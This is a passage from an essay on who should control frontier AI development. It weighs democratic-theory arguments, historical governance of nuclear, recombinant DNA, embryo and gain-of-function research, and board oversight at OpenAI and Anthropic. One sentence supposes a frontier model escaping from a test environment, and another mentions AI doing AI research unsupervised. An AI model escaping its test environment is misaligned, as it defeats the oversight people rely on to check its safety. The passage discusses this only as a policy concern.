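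A public decision would also need to be about something clearly defined. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is a highly contested notion and that focusing on it makes it harder to choose good research goals. Lazar and Pascal define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. A developer can't know in advance which training run will produce such a system, particularly if AI matches people at programming long before it matches them at something else. Legislators could more easily require permission for specified steps, such as training above a certain scale or letting AI systems do AI research without supervision. But that would involve a series of smaller decisions rather than the one great choice that Lazar and Pascal describe.

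If voters gave permission to go ahead, Lazar and Pascal would also want a large publicly funded research programme alongside the companies, because they expect that investors would otherwise set the agenda.

### AI as a political technology

Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of the technology. He borrows a distinction from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who thought that a technology could be political in two ways:

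1. AI systems settle political disputes through their design, and they also sustain, and depend on, particular kinds of social order.
2. Anything that does this is a proper object of democratic control.
3. So AI systems are proper objects of democratic control.

One of his examples is an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud in Kentucky. Officials withdrew it, but social work there remained automated and less skilled, so the software had changed how the state treated poor people without anybody voting for the change. He gives large language models as an example of technology favouring a social order, because training them takes so much computing power that it suits a market with a few very large companies.

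The argument's weak point is its premise that anything political may properly be put under public control. Newspapers and universities also influence political disputes, and democracies have good reasons for not letting governments run them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons partly answers this objection by making control proportionate to a system's power over collective life. He would have the public decide mainly what AI may be used for and leave most technical design to developers.

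He thinks controlling what gets built is usually impractical, since anyone with coding skills, a laptop and an internet connection can build many kinds of model. That is true of AI in general, but frontier training needs enormous computing power, as he mentions, and a state could find and control the facilities that provide it much more easily than it could control laptops.

A libertarian might object that AI models belong to the companies that build them. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that AI systems often depend on open-source code, public subsidies and unjustly acquired data, so their owners can hardly claim to have made them alone. This reply weakens the claim to absolute ownership but does not establish how much control the public should have. For dangerous systems, a simpler reply is that owning something does not entitle a person to endanger others. Even the libertarian Nozick accepted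 that people may prohibit risky activities, provided they compensate those disadvantaged by the prohibition.

### Whose values define acceptable risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp turned the question towards the people who study catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they criticised research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Their argument has roughly this form:

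1. Deciding what counts as a catastrophe, and how much risk is acceptable, requires value judgements.
2. The most influential researchers in the field hold unusual values and come from a small, unrepresentative part of humanity.
3. Such a group should not make these judgements for everyone else.
4. So a much broader public should help to make them.

The definition of existential catastrophe can affect how people judge a permanent ban on AGI. Under one definition, which has been criticised, permanently failing to reach advanced technology can count as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lives comfortably for millions of years. People who accept that definition could regard a ban as a disaster in itself, while people who simply want humanity to survive might regard it as the safest choice available.

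In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a similar complaint, that AI safety researchers are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds. They present it as part of a caricature of two camps fighting over AI, which they consider misleading. They also give the main reply, that studying catastrophic scenarios is worthwhile whatever else the people doing it believe.

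The reply works for matters of fact. Whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon does not depend on the background of the person who tests it. But a test cannot show whether a cure for cancer would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, and on questions like that Cremer and Kemp have a strong point. Their argument does not imply that the public would accept less risk, because an unrepresentative group could just as well be more cautious than everyone else.

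### Whether many people judge better than a few

Arguments that public control would produce better decisions often start from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

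Imagine a vote on whether a model's safeguards will hold against a determined attacker. The chance that the majority gets it right is:

| Chance that each voter is right | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |

As the bottom row shows, if each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, perhaps because most voters learned about AI from the same misleading films, a large electorate will almost certainly be wrong.

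Shared evidence can similarly make majority decisions less reliable, even when voters are fairly competent on average. Suppose that on two-thirds of questions the available evidence points the right way and each voter has a 70% chance of being right, while on the other third it is misleading and each has a 40% chance. The average is 60%. If the voters' errors were independent, a majority of 1,001 would almost never be wrong. Instead, the majority is right only about 67% of the time, because it is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading. A panel of 11 would do slightly better, at 70%, because a small group occasionally gets the misleading questions right by luck.

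Steingrüber and Baum note that a version of the theorem still holds under weaker conditions, but supporters of democracy would have to show that AI decisions meet those conditions. They add that the theorem also applies to groups of experts. If 11 experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right 99% of the time.

They also point out that the theorem needs a correct answer for voters to find. This is a problem for anyone who uses it to justify public control of AI, because experts have the greatest advantage on the questions that most clearly have correct answers, such as whether safeguards will hold. The public's claim to decide is stronger on how much risk to accept, but that question may have no correct answer.

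In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore argued that a group's success at solving problems depends on how differently its members think as well as how able they are. Political problems are unpredictable, so nobody knows in advance whose way of thinking will help. She concluded that the safest course is to include everyone, or a random sample if the full group is too large.

Landemore drew on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). In their simulation, solvers search for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 points, and each solver tests jumps of three fixed lengths. When one can't find a higher number, the next takes over from the same point. Randomly chosen groups beat groups of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers used similar jumps and got stuck in the same places.

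The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Hong and Page also proved a theorem, and she argued that its assumptions nearly guaranteed its conclusion. In the proof, some available solver can always improve on any answer short of the best, so a large enough random group never stays stuck. But the group of top solvers is in effect made up of copies of one solver who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also attributed the random groups' success in the simulation to randomness rather than diversity, though Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in a 2019 paper.

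Whatever the outcome of that dispute, the model applies only if everyone can recognise a better answer when they see it. Looking for ways to break an AI system's safeguards meets this condition reasonably well, since an attack either works or fails. Developers therefore have good reason to invite many different kinds of people to try. Setting an acceptable level of risk doesn't meet the condition, because people who disagree about values will not agree on which answer is better.

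Diversity can also bring in knowledge that experts lack. Murphy and Taylor (2023) argue in *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* that community participation makes AI less harmful by incorporating local knowledge. Nurses, for example, probably know things about a hospital that the designers of its software have missed. But local knowledge seems less likely to reveal whether a frontier model will escape from a test environment.

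### Self-governing science

The argument over who should direct research is much older than AI. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared scientists to people working on a giant jigsaw puzzle, each watching what the others have done and looking for the next piece that fits. He argued that a central authority could not coordinate them as well, because nobody knows enough to predict where the next discovery will come from. Polanyi concluded that outsiders who steer science towards social goals can only hold it back.

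To illustrate how unpredictable research is, Polanyi recalled a BBC radio programme in January 1945 on which somebody asked him and Bertrand Russell what practical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The story supports Polanyi's claim that nobody can plan discovery. It also shows how a discovery can endanger people who had no part in making it. Scientific judgement about which work is promising does not address that danger.

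Philip Kitcher offered the main alternative in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He called science "well-ordered" when its agenda matches what representative citizens would choose after ideal deliberation. These citizens would learn from experts what each line of research might achieve. They would then listen to one another's needs, revise their preferences and look for an agenda that all could accept, within moral limits on how scientists may work. Kitcher opposed putting research to a popular vote, which he thought would create a tyranny of the ignorant.

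Because the deliberation is imaginary, anyone can claim that ideal citizens would have agreed with them. Real citizens' assemblies could provide some evidence, though their members have limited time and may depend heavily on whoever chooses the experts.

Polanyi's argument supports the independence of frontier AI companies less than it might appear to, because it concerns scientists who choose their own problems and publish their results for others to judge. Employees of an AI company work on what its executives choose, and often cannot publish. The argument better supports the independence of academic researchers. It is also a reason for officials to restrict particular dangerous projects rather than plan the whole field.

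### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich raises five objections to calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI.

Himmelreich argues first that calls for public participation in AI have weak grounds. According to the reconstruction of his view in *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), participation takes many resources, and it could be justified by coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these. When a court uses an algorithm, for example, the coercive power still belongs to the court.

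Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people cannot opt out of AI once hospitals, banks and courts rely on it. This stretches the meaning of coercion, since people can hardly opt out of electricity either. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue more convincingly in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that social networks and search engines could not have their present influence without their algorithms, so it makes little sense to attribute all of that influence to the institutions that use those algorithms. Their argument is even stronger for a frontier model that helps someone release a virus, because its effects would be pervasive whichever institution had built it.

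Himmelreich also objects that democratising AI would be redundant because it overlaps with existing governance. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers that existing rules rarely let the public decide whether AI should be used at all in a given field, such as child protection. Himmelreich could fairly reply that legislatures already have the power to decide this. His objection counts against creating a new assembly to make these decisions, but not against legislatures making them.

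He also objects that participation requires resources that the worst-off lack, such as time, money and the freedom to organise, so it can create new injustices. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and finding other ways to represent people who cannot take part. Sortition also reduces the total time required. If each of about 260 million American adults spent one hour on a question, that would take more than 30 million working days, whereas a thousand people meeting for ten days would take 10,000.

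The fourth objection is that democratising AI is morally short-sighted and creates new moral problems. A majority might, for instance, approve a policing system that mistreats a minority. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that democratic governance alone does not guarantee fairness. Following the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, they would give oppressed groups guaranteed representation and require decision-makers to take their views seriously. This reduces the problem, but a determined majority can still outvote these groups, so minorities would also need legal rights.

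Finally, Himmelreich thinks that participation is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with him about participation that a company controls. They compare such a company to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects may live well but have no guarantee that this will last. They propose giving participation legal force, with an independent person in the design process and a right for participants to contest how developers use their input.

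Himmelreich instead wants to improve the democratic quality of administrative and executive decisions. This approach seems well suited to frontier AI, where decisions are technical and come too often for mass participation. It is also closer to his opponents' position than his title suggests. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, for example, wants an agency independent of the executive to supervise how governments use AI. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but they too accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

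### Ignorant voters

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) challenges both ordinary elections and new forms of participation. A single vote almost never changes the result, so most citizens have little reason to learn about politics, and many who do follow it are partisans who dismiss inconvenient evidence. Brennan argues that people have a right to competent decisions from anyone who holds power over them. He thinks that if electorates regularly fail to decide competently, a system that gives more power to knowledgeable people could be better.

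Samuel Bagg's *The Power of the Multitude* (2018) may offer the best reply to the objection that voters lack expertise. It defends democracy mainly as a way to stop powerful groups from capturing the state. Voters do not need much expertise for that, only the ability to remove a government that serves a narrow interest. On this view, handing AI decisions to the best-informed people would be dangerous, because many of them work for AI companies or hope to.

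Bogiatzis-Gibbons would let lay people decide questions about values and binding limits, and leave technical measurements to specialists. Experts would testify to the lay people and face adversarial questioning. He warns that the experts must include people who disagree with one another, or they could capture the process. Members of a small assembly have more reason to learn about the issues than ordinary voters, because one vote in a hundred may well decide the outcome.

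Brennan's argument gives little support to leaving decisions about AI research to companies. Their staff may be highly competent at predicting what a model will do, but that does not make them impartial about risks to other people.

### People without a vote

National democracy leaves out foreigners and people not yet born, though today's decisions could harm both. If exposure to serious harm entitles people to a say, a national electorate has no right to impose that risk on them. Future people might have the most to lose from extinction, and they cannot vote or protest.

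Tyler John and William MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021) proposes citizens' assemblies specifically to represent future generations. Members would have to guess what those generations want, and no future person could dismiss them for guessing badly. Foreigners can speak for themselves, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests international forums for them, though he thinks states are very unlikely to give votes to non-citizens or accept binding decisions.

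A company's shareholders do not represent future people or most foreigners either. The exclusion of these groups is therefore a reason to extend public control where possible, rather than a reason to favour the present arrangement.

### Safety and legitimacy

The jury theorem, Landemore's argument and Brennan's objection bear on safety because they all concern the quality of decisions. Together they suggest that public control would help most if participants were well informed, heard from experts who disagree and were independent of the companies. Bagg's reply also bears on safety, since a captured regulator would probably tolerate more danger. Polanyi's argument is mostly about scientific progress, which can make AI safer or more dangerous.

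The all-affected principle, the argument from coercion and the claim that AI is political concern only legitimacy. Cremer and Kemp's argument is also mainly about legitimacy, although a broader group might notice dangers that specialists had missed. Lazar and Pascal's case is partly about legitimacy and partly about risk, because the reason for demanding permission in advance is strongest if mistakes would be irreversible. Himmelreich's objections are mostly about legitimacy and justice, with little about accidents.

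In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), which Wielinga and Buijsman describe, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. When people could discuss the result and change it, they considered the procedure fairer, even though 80% of the groups left the division as it was. This may be because people value having control for its own sake, though Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the discussion may instead have convinced them that the division was already the best available. If people do value control for its own sake, AI companies could be denying them something important even if the companies make every decision well.

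## How earlier hazardous research was governed

American and British governments have several times had to decide who should control research that might harm people outside the laboratory. They have given control to an agency that also promoted the technology, the scientists themselves, a committee of city residents, a licensing body led by non-specialists, and officials who award grants.

### Atomic energy

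In late 1945 Congress considered the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the armed forces a large role in running nuclear research. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, scientists became political activists over the issue. On 1 August 1946 President Truman signed an act that put the nuclear programme under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes as a five-member civilian board. The president appointed the members, the Senate confirmed them, and a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives oversaw their work.

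Civilian control left the final decision to an elected politician. In October 1949 the scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners also advised against it. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Few voters could have weighed the arguments, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made most information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Secrecy also hid information that had little to do with national security. In a 1947 memo, the AEC told staff to withhold documents about radiation experiments on people if the documents might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

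A second act, in 1954, opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. According to an official history quoted in DocsTeach's *War Department Press Release Announcing the Transfer of the Atomic Energy Program*, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry's growth. The two aims conflicted in 1956 over a reactor that a group of companies wanted to build near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The AEC withheld their report from the public and issued the construction permit. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

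By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power thought that one agency should not both promote it and regulate its safety. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had done both, and gave promotion to the Energy Research and Development Administration and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to EBSCO's summary. Separating the two jobs did not by itself make the new regulator competent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the regulator, as then organised and staffed, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

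### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could turn human cells cancerous in the laboratory, and colleagues who knew more about microbes persuaded him to drop the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most dangerous kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms, until the risks were better understood. Cook-Deegan knew of nobody who had broken this voluntary pause when he wrote the paper *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for a federal bioethics commission.

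The researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, lists 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and four lawyers as attending. The organisers confined the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the question of whether anyone should do the research. They had invited a member of Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, but when he couldn't come, they turned down the junior colleague he suggested.

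Some participants feared that admitting to any hazard would make the pause permanent, while others feared that governments would ban the work if scientists looked careless. Berg later recalled that they broke the deadlock by estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. They also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to run in any existing laboratory.

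The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines. Peterson points out that NIH was poorly placed to do so because it had no legal power to regulate and could bind only its own staff and the people it paid. It also had too few staff to check on them and an interest in encouraging the research it funded. In 1975 its advisory committee drafted rules that many biologists considered laxer than the Asilomar recommendations. Forty-eight of them signed a protest, newspapers reported the dispute, and the committee tightened the draft before NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. Over the next few years, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none passed, partly because scientists lobbied to keep the matter with NIH.

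A 1977 breach of NIH's rules showed how the agency handled bad news. Two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned rat genes using a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. Cook-Deegan says the breach began as a misunderstanding. One of the researchers learned of the problem in February. He destroyed the bacteria in March, after his laboratory chief had discussed the problem with NIH's deputy director. In May the laboratory announced at a press conference that it had cloned the insulin gene, but it did not mention the breach. The public learned of the breach in September from a reporter at *Science*. The experiment had not been dangerous, and the certified plasmid the researcher used for his second attempt was less safe than the one he had given up.

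### The Cambridge board

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for work that the NIH guidelines classed as P3, the second most dangerous of four levels. P3 laboratories restrict entry and keep their air pressure low so that microbes do not drift out. The City Council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH released the guidelines. Professors and deans from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) testified, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

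After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at P3 and at P4, the most dangerous level. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that Harvard representatives had arranged the speakers on both sides. It also objected to letting lower-level experiments continue, arguing that they had almost no physical containment and might prove just as risky.

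The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Sullivan explained in the letter announcing its members (City of Cambridge, 1976) why he had rejected two other designs. He expected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens to split into camps, each trying to win over the neutrals. He rejected a board of scientists because the disagreement was among scientists, and he doubted he could find qualified people without fixed views. He also worried about letting scientists with an interest in the experiments control them.

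Sullivan therefore chose residents from different parts of the city. They included a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor, with the city's health commissioner as chair. Science for the People counted nine appointees, while a later account in Cambridge Day gives seven. He asked them whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. They could hire consultants with his approval and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports, but they had no power to decide anything.

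In September the council extended the moratorium by three more months. The board's members met twice a week for four months and, according to Cambridge Day, ran the board like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. In December they unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who had been one of the critics, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had educated itself well and "exercised sober judgement". One member told the Crimson that the extra safeguards came from reports by other groups, so the board chose among expert proposals rather than inventing its own.

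On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to turn the recommendations into law. The Harvard Crimson reported that Mayor Alfred Vellucci had wanted a complete ban but voted for the ordinance when that failed.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work. P3 experiments had to use microbes weakened so that they would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Laboratories had to train their staff, report unusual illnesses and put a community representative on their safety committees. They also had to keep out rodents and insects, which was difficult to do. The Harvard Crimson reported that Wald had told a public forum he thought the ants in Harvard's biology building were impossible to eradicate.

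A new city committee reviewed proposals and inspected laboratories. The city's ordinance banned anything that NIH considered more hazardous than P3 work with weakened microbes. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close them down. In 1980 the council brought the board back to study commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

Residents with no research experience in biology understood a technical dispute well enough to satisfy people on both sides, while delaying the riskier experiments by seven months. It is harder to say whether they made anyone safer, because the board never had to catch a real danger that the experts had missed. Scientific workshops in 1977 and 1978 generally concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and Peterson reports no escapes from laboratories after the work resumed.

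### Embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978, when no British law governed what scientists could do with human embryos outside the body. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee of 16, which included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and one embryologist. Two years later the committee recommended a licensing authority with a lay chair, and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the first sign of the body's axis appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. The limit was also easy to enforce because it was a fixed number of days. Three members dissented because they opposed all research on embryos.

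Parliament took another six years to act. In 1985 MPs voted 238–66 in favour of a bill that would have stopped embryo research, but its opponents used up the time for debate. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body the same year. By 1990 opinion had changed, and MPs voted 364–193 to allow research.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the authority that Warnock's committee had recommended, and it began issuing licences in 1991. Researchers need a licence for each project, even if it is privately funded. They can be imprisoned for up to two years for working without one and up to ten for keeping an embryo past the limit. The act barred doctors, embryo researchers and people who fund embryo research from being chair or deputy chair, and limited them to fewer than half of the other seats.

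Cook-Deegan compared how different countries would treat a proposed technique for replacing a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with a donor's. American reviewers could have considered it after changing one sentence in their guidelines. In Germany it was very likely a crime, and British law seemed to rule it out. But Britain's Parliament approved the technique in 2015, after scientific reviews and public consultation, and the country's fertility authority licensed the first clinic in 2017. The US Congress stopped regulators from considering applications, and in 2016 a New York fertility team completed the treatment in Mexico. Britain's strict rules may have made its politicians more willing to permit something new, because they trusted the authority to supervise it.

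The British dispute over embryo research, however, was mostly about the moral status of the embryo, and the research did not put bystanders' lives at risk. The authority's record is therefore better evidence about whether the public will accept a licensing system than about whether such a system prevents disasters.

### Gain-of-function virology

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, sometimes making it spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. After accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding in October 2014 for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It could only ask privately funded researchers to stop.

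NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new review system was ready. A committee at the Department of Health and Human Services would examine risky proposals, but only those that the agencies funding them chose to refer. Over the next five years, the agencies referred only a handful.

The best-known dispute concerns EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit whose partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology modified bat coronaviruses with NIH money. NIH had decided that the work did not need the special review. In 2021 it told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one modified virus made mice sicker than the original. EcoHealth disputed NIH's claim. NIH also said that the viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have started the pandemic, whose origin remains disputed.

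President Trump ordered a new policy on gain-of-function research in May 2025, and the White House approved it on 20 July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and sends possible cases to an independent review body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Institutions must screen all their life-sciences research, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Like the break-up of the AEC, the policy takes some decisions away from the agencies that promote the work.

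Scientists mostly complain that the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research is vague. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the policy seems to cover all pathogens rather than a fixed list. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said it could prove too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Some 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 are still suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

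The government scheduled the policy to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy would not stop a company or foundation from paying for the same experiments. According to the policy text quoted by Jones Day (2026), Congress would have to pass a law to stop such research by everyone in the United States.

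### Comparing the cases

| | Who could say no | Promotion separate from safety | Lay participation | Speed | Movement of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic energy** | AEC, Congress and president | Only after 1974 | Almost none | 20 years to separate the two roles | Little, though other countries built their own programmes |
| **Recombinant DNA, national** | NIH, for work it funded | No | A minority of advisers | 23 months from pause to guidelines | Some |
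| **Recombinant DNA, Cambridge** | City Council | Yes | Most of the board | 7 months from moratorium to ordinance | Some |
| **British embryo research** | Licensing authority, within limits set by Parliament | Yes | Lay chair and majority | 9 years from committee to first licences | Some patients went abroad |
| **Gain-of-function** | Funding agencies, with a separate review body under the 2026 policy | Partly, under the 2026 policy | Very little | 38 months for the first pause | Unclear, since private work need not be reported |

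Bodies that promoted research had trouble regulating it. The AEC hid its advisers' warning about the Detroit reactor, NIH did not publicise the San Francisco breach, and agencies that funded virology referred few of their own projects for review. No comparable failure stands out in the records of the Cambridge board or the British authority. This is the most consistent pattern in the cases, and it is a reason not to let an AI company, or a government department whose main aim is to develop AI before its rivals, be the only judge of its own systems.

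Control through grants also fails to reach privately funded research. The United States withheld federal money from research on in vitro fertilisation for most of the period after 1980, and the work continued in private clinics. Cook-Deegan cites a 1988 finding by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment that, by withholding funds, the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field. Frontier AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so conditions on research grants would have little effect on them. A licensing requirement that applied to everyone, as some people now propose for AI, would cover these companies too.

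Both bodies with strong lay participation let research go ahead under conditions. That is some evidence against the fear that ordinary people will ban whatever frightens them. But Sullivan picked the Cambridge members and ministers appointed the British ones, so neither group was randomly sampled or elected.

Strict local rules did push some work elsewhere. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, because the work needed P4 containment. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy, violating American rules. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. But these were exceptions, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Clear rules that applied to every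 laboratory may have reassured companies that the city would not suddenly ban their work.

### How far the comparison reaches

These are only a few cases, and people remember them partly because of how they turned out. Asilomar is famous as a success, but it might be remembered differently if one of the approved experiments had started an epidemic. They also leave out Sverdlovsk, where anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet military laboratory in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Soviet state control, with no public scrutiny, was probably worse than anything in the American or British record.

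Researchers also cannot rerun the cases under different rules. Cambridge had no recombinant DNA disaster, but neither did cities that relied on the NIH guidelines alone, so Cambridge's additional safeguards had no visible effect on safety. A record without accidents could mean that regulation prevented them or that the danger was imaginary.

AI differs from most of this research in ways that could make it easier to govern in some respects and harder in others. Many universities could afford recombinant DNA work, but frontier training is closer to early nuclear power because it needs large computing facilities that are easy to locate. The Asilomar scientists expected to publish their results, while AI companies keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons. Berg and his colleagues risked losing time and scientific credit by pausing. A company that pauses may also lose customers and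 investors.

Pace may be the most awkward difference. Seven months is fast for a public body, but an AI company can release a new generation of models in that time. NIH could relax its guidelines as evidence built up because the bacteria in its laboratories stayed much the same from year to year. Evidence that last year's AI model was safe is much less useful for judging a more capable successor.

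## How AI companies govern themselves

OpenAI has a non-profit foundation and Anthropic has a trust, each placed above the executives to hold the company to a public purpose. Charters, share filings and safety policies show what powers these bodies have, but not whether their members would use those powers to stop a profitable release.

Both businesses are now public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the difference using Elon Musk's bid for Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of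 a public benefit corporation could have taken that concern into account.

The law lets such directors protect the public but hardly forces them to. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and in a listed company they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A company's stated purpose can also be very broad. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's purpose in 2021 was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that the company later changed this to humanity's "long term benefit". A director could cite either version to justify releasing a model quickly or holding it back.

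### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free from any need to earn a financial return. In its 2018 charter, it said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In 2019, needing far more money than donors were giving, OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investment and pay limited returns. The non-profit's board still controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explained.

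On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom held valuable equity in OpenAI, then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

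An independent review concluded in 2024 that OpenAI's directors had fired Sam Altman the previous year because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety. The firing is therefore weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. However, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the two explanations overlap, because directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

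The crisis at OpenAI is evidence of the limits of a board's legal power. The board had the right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision. But it could not make the employees stay, and without them it would have had little left to govern. The directors had told the staff very little about their reasons, and might have kept more of their support by explaining the decision better.

### The settlement of 2025

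In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which its non-profit would no longer control its business. It abandoned that plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 the two officials accepted a different restructuring. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and took a 26% stake.

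The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI through its right to appoint and remove every director of the company, which OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum with California's attorney general (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The Foundation's 26% stake would not give it control by itself.

The memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under the terms Delaware's attorney general announced, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. That is stricter than the law for other public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits with other interests.

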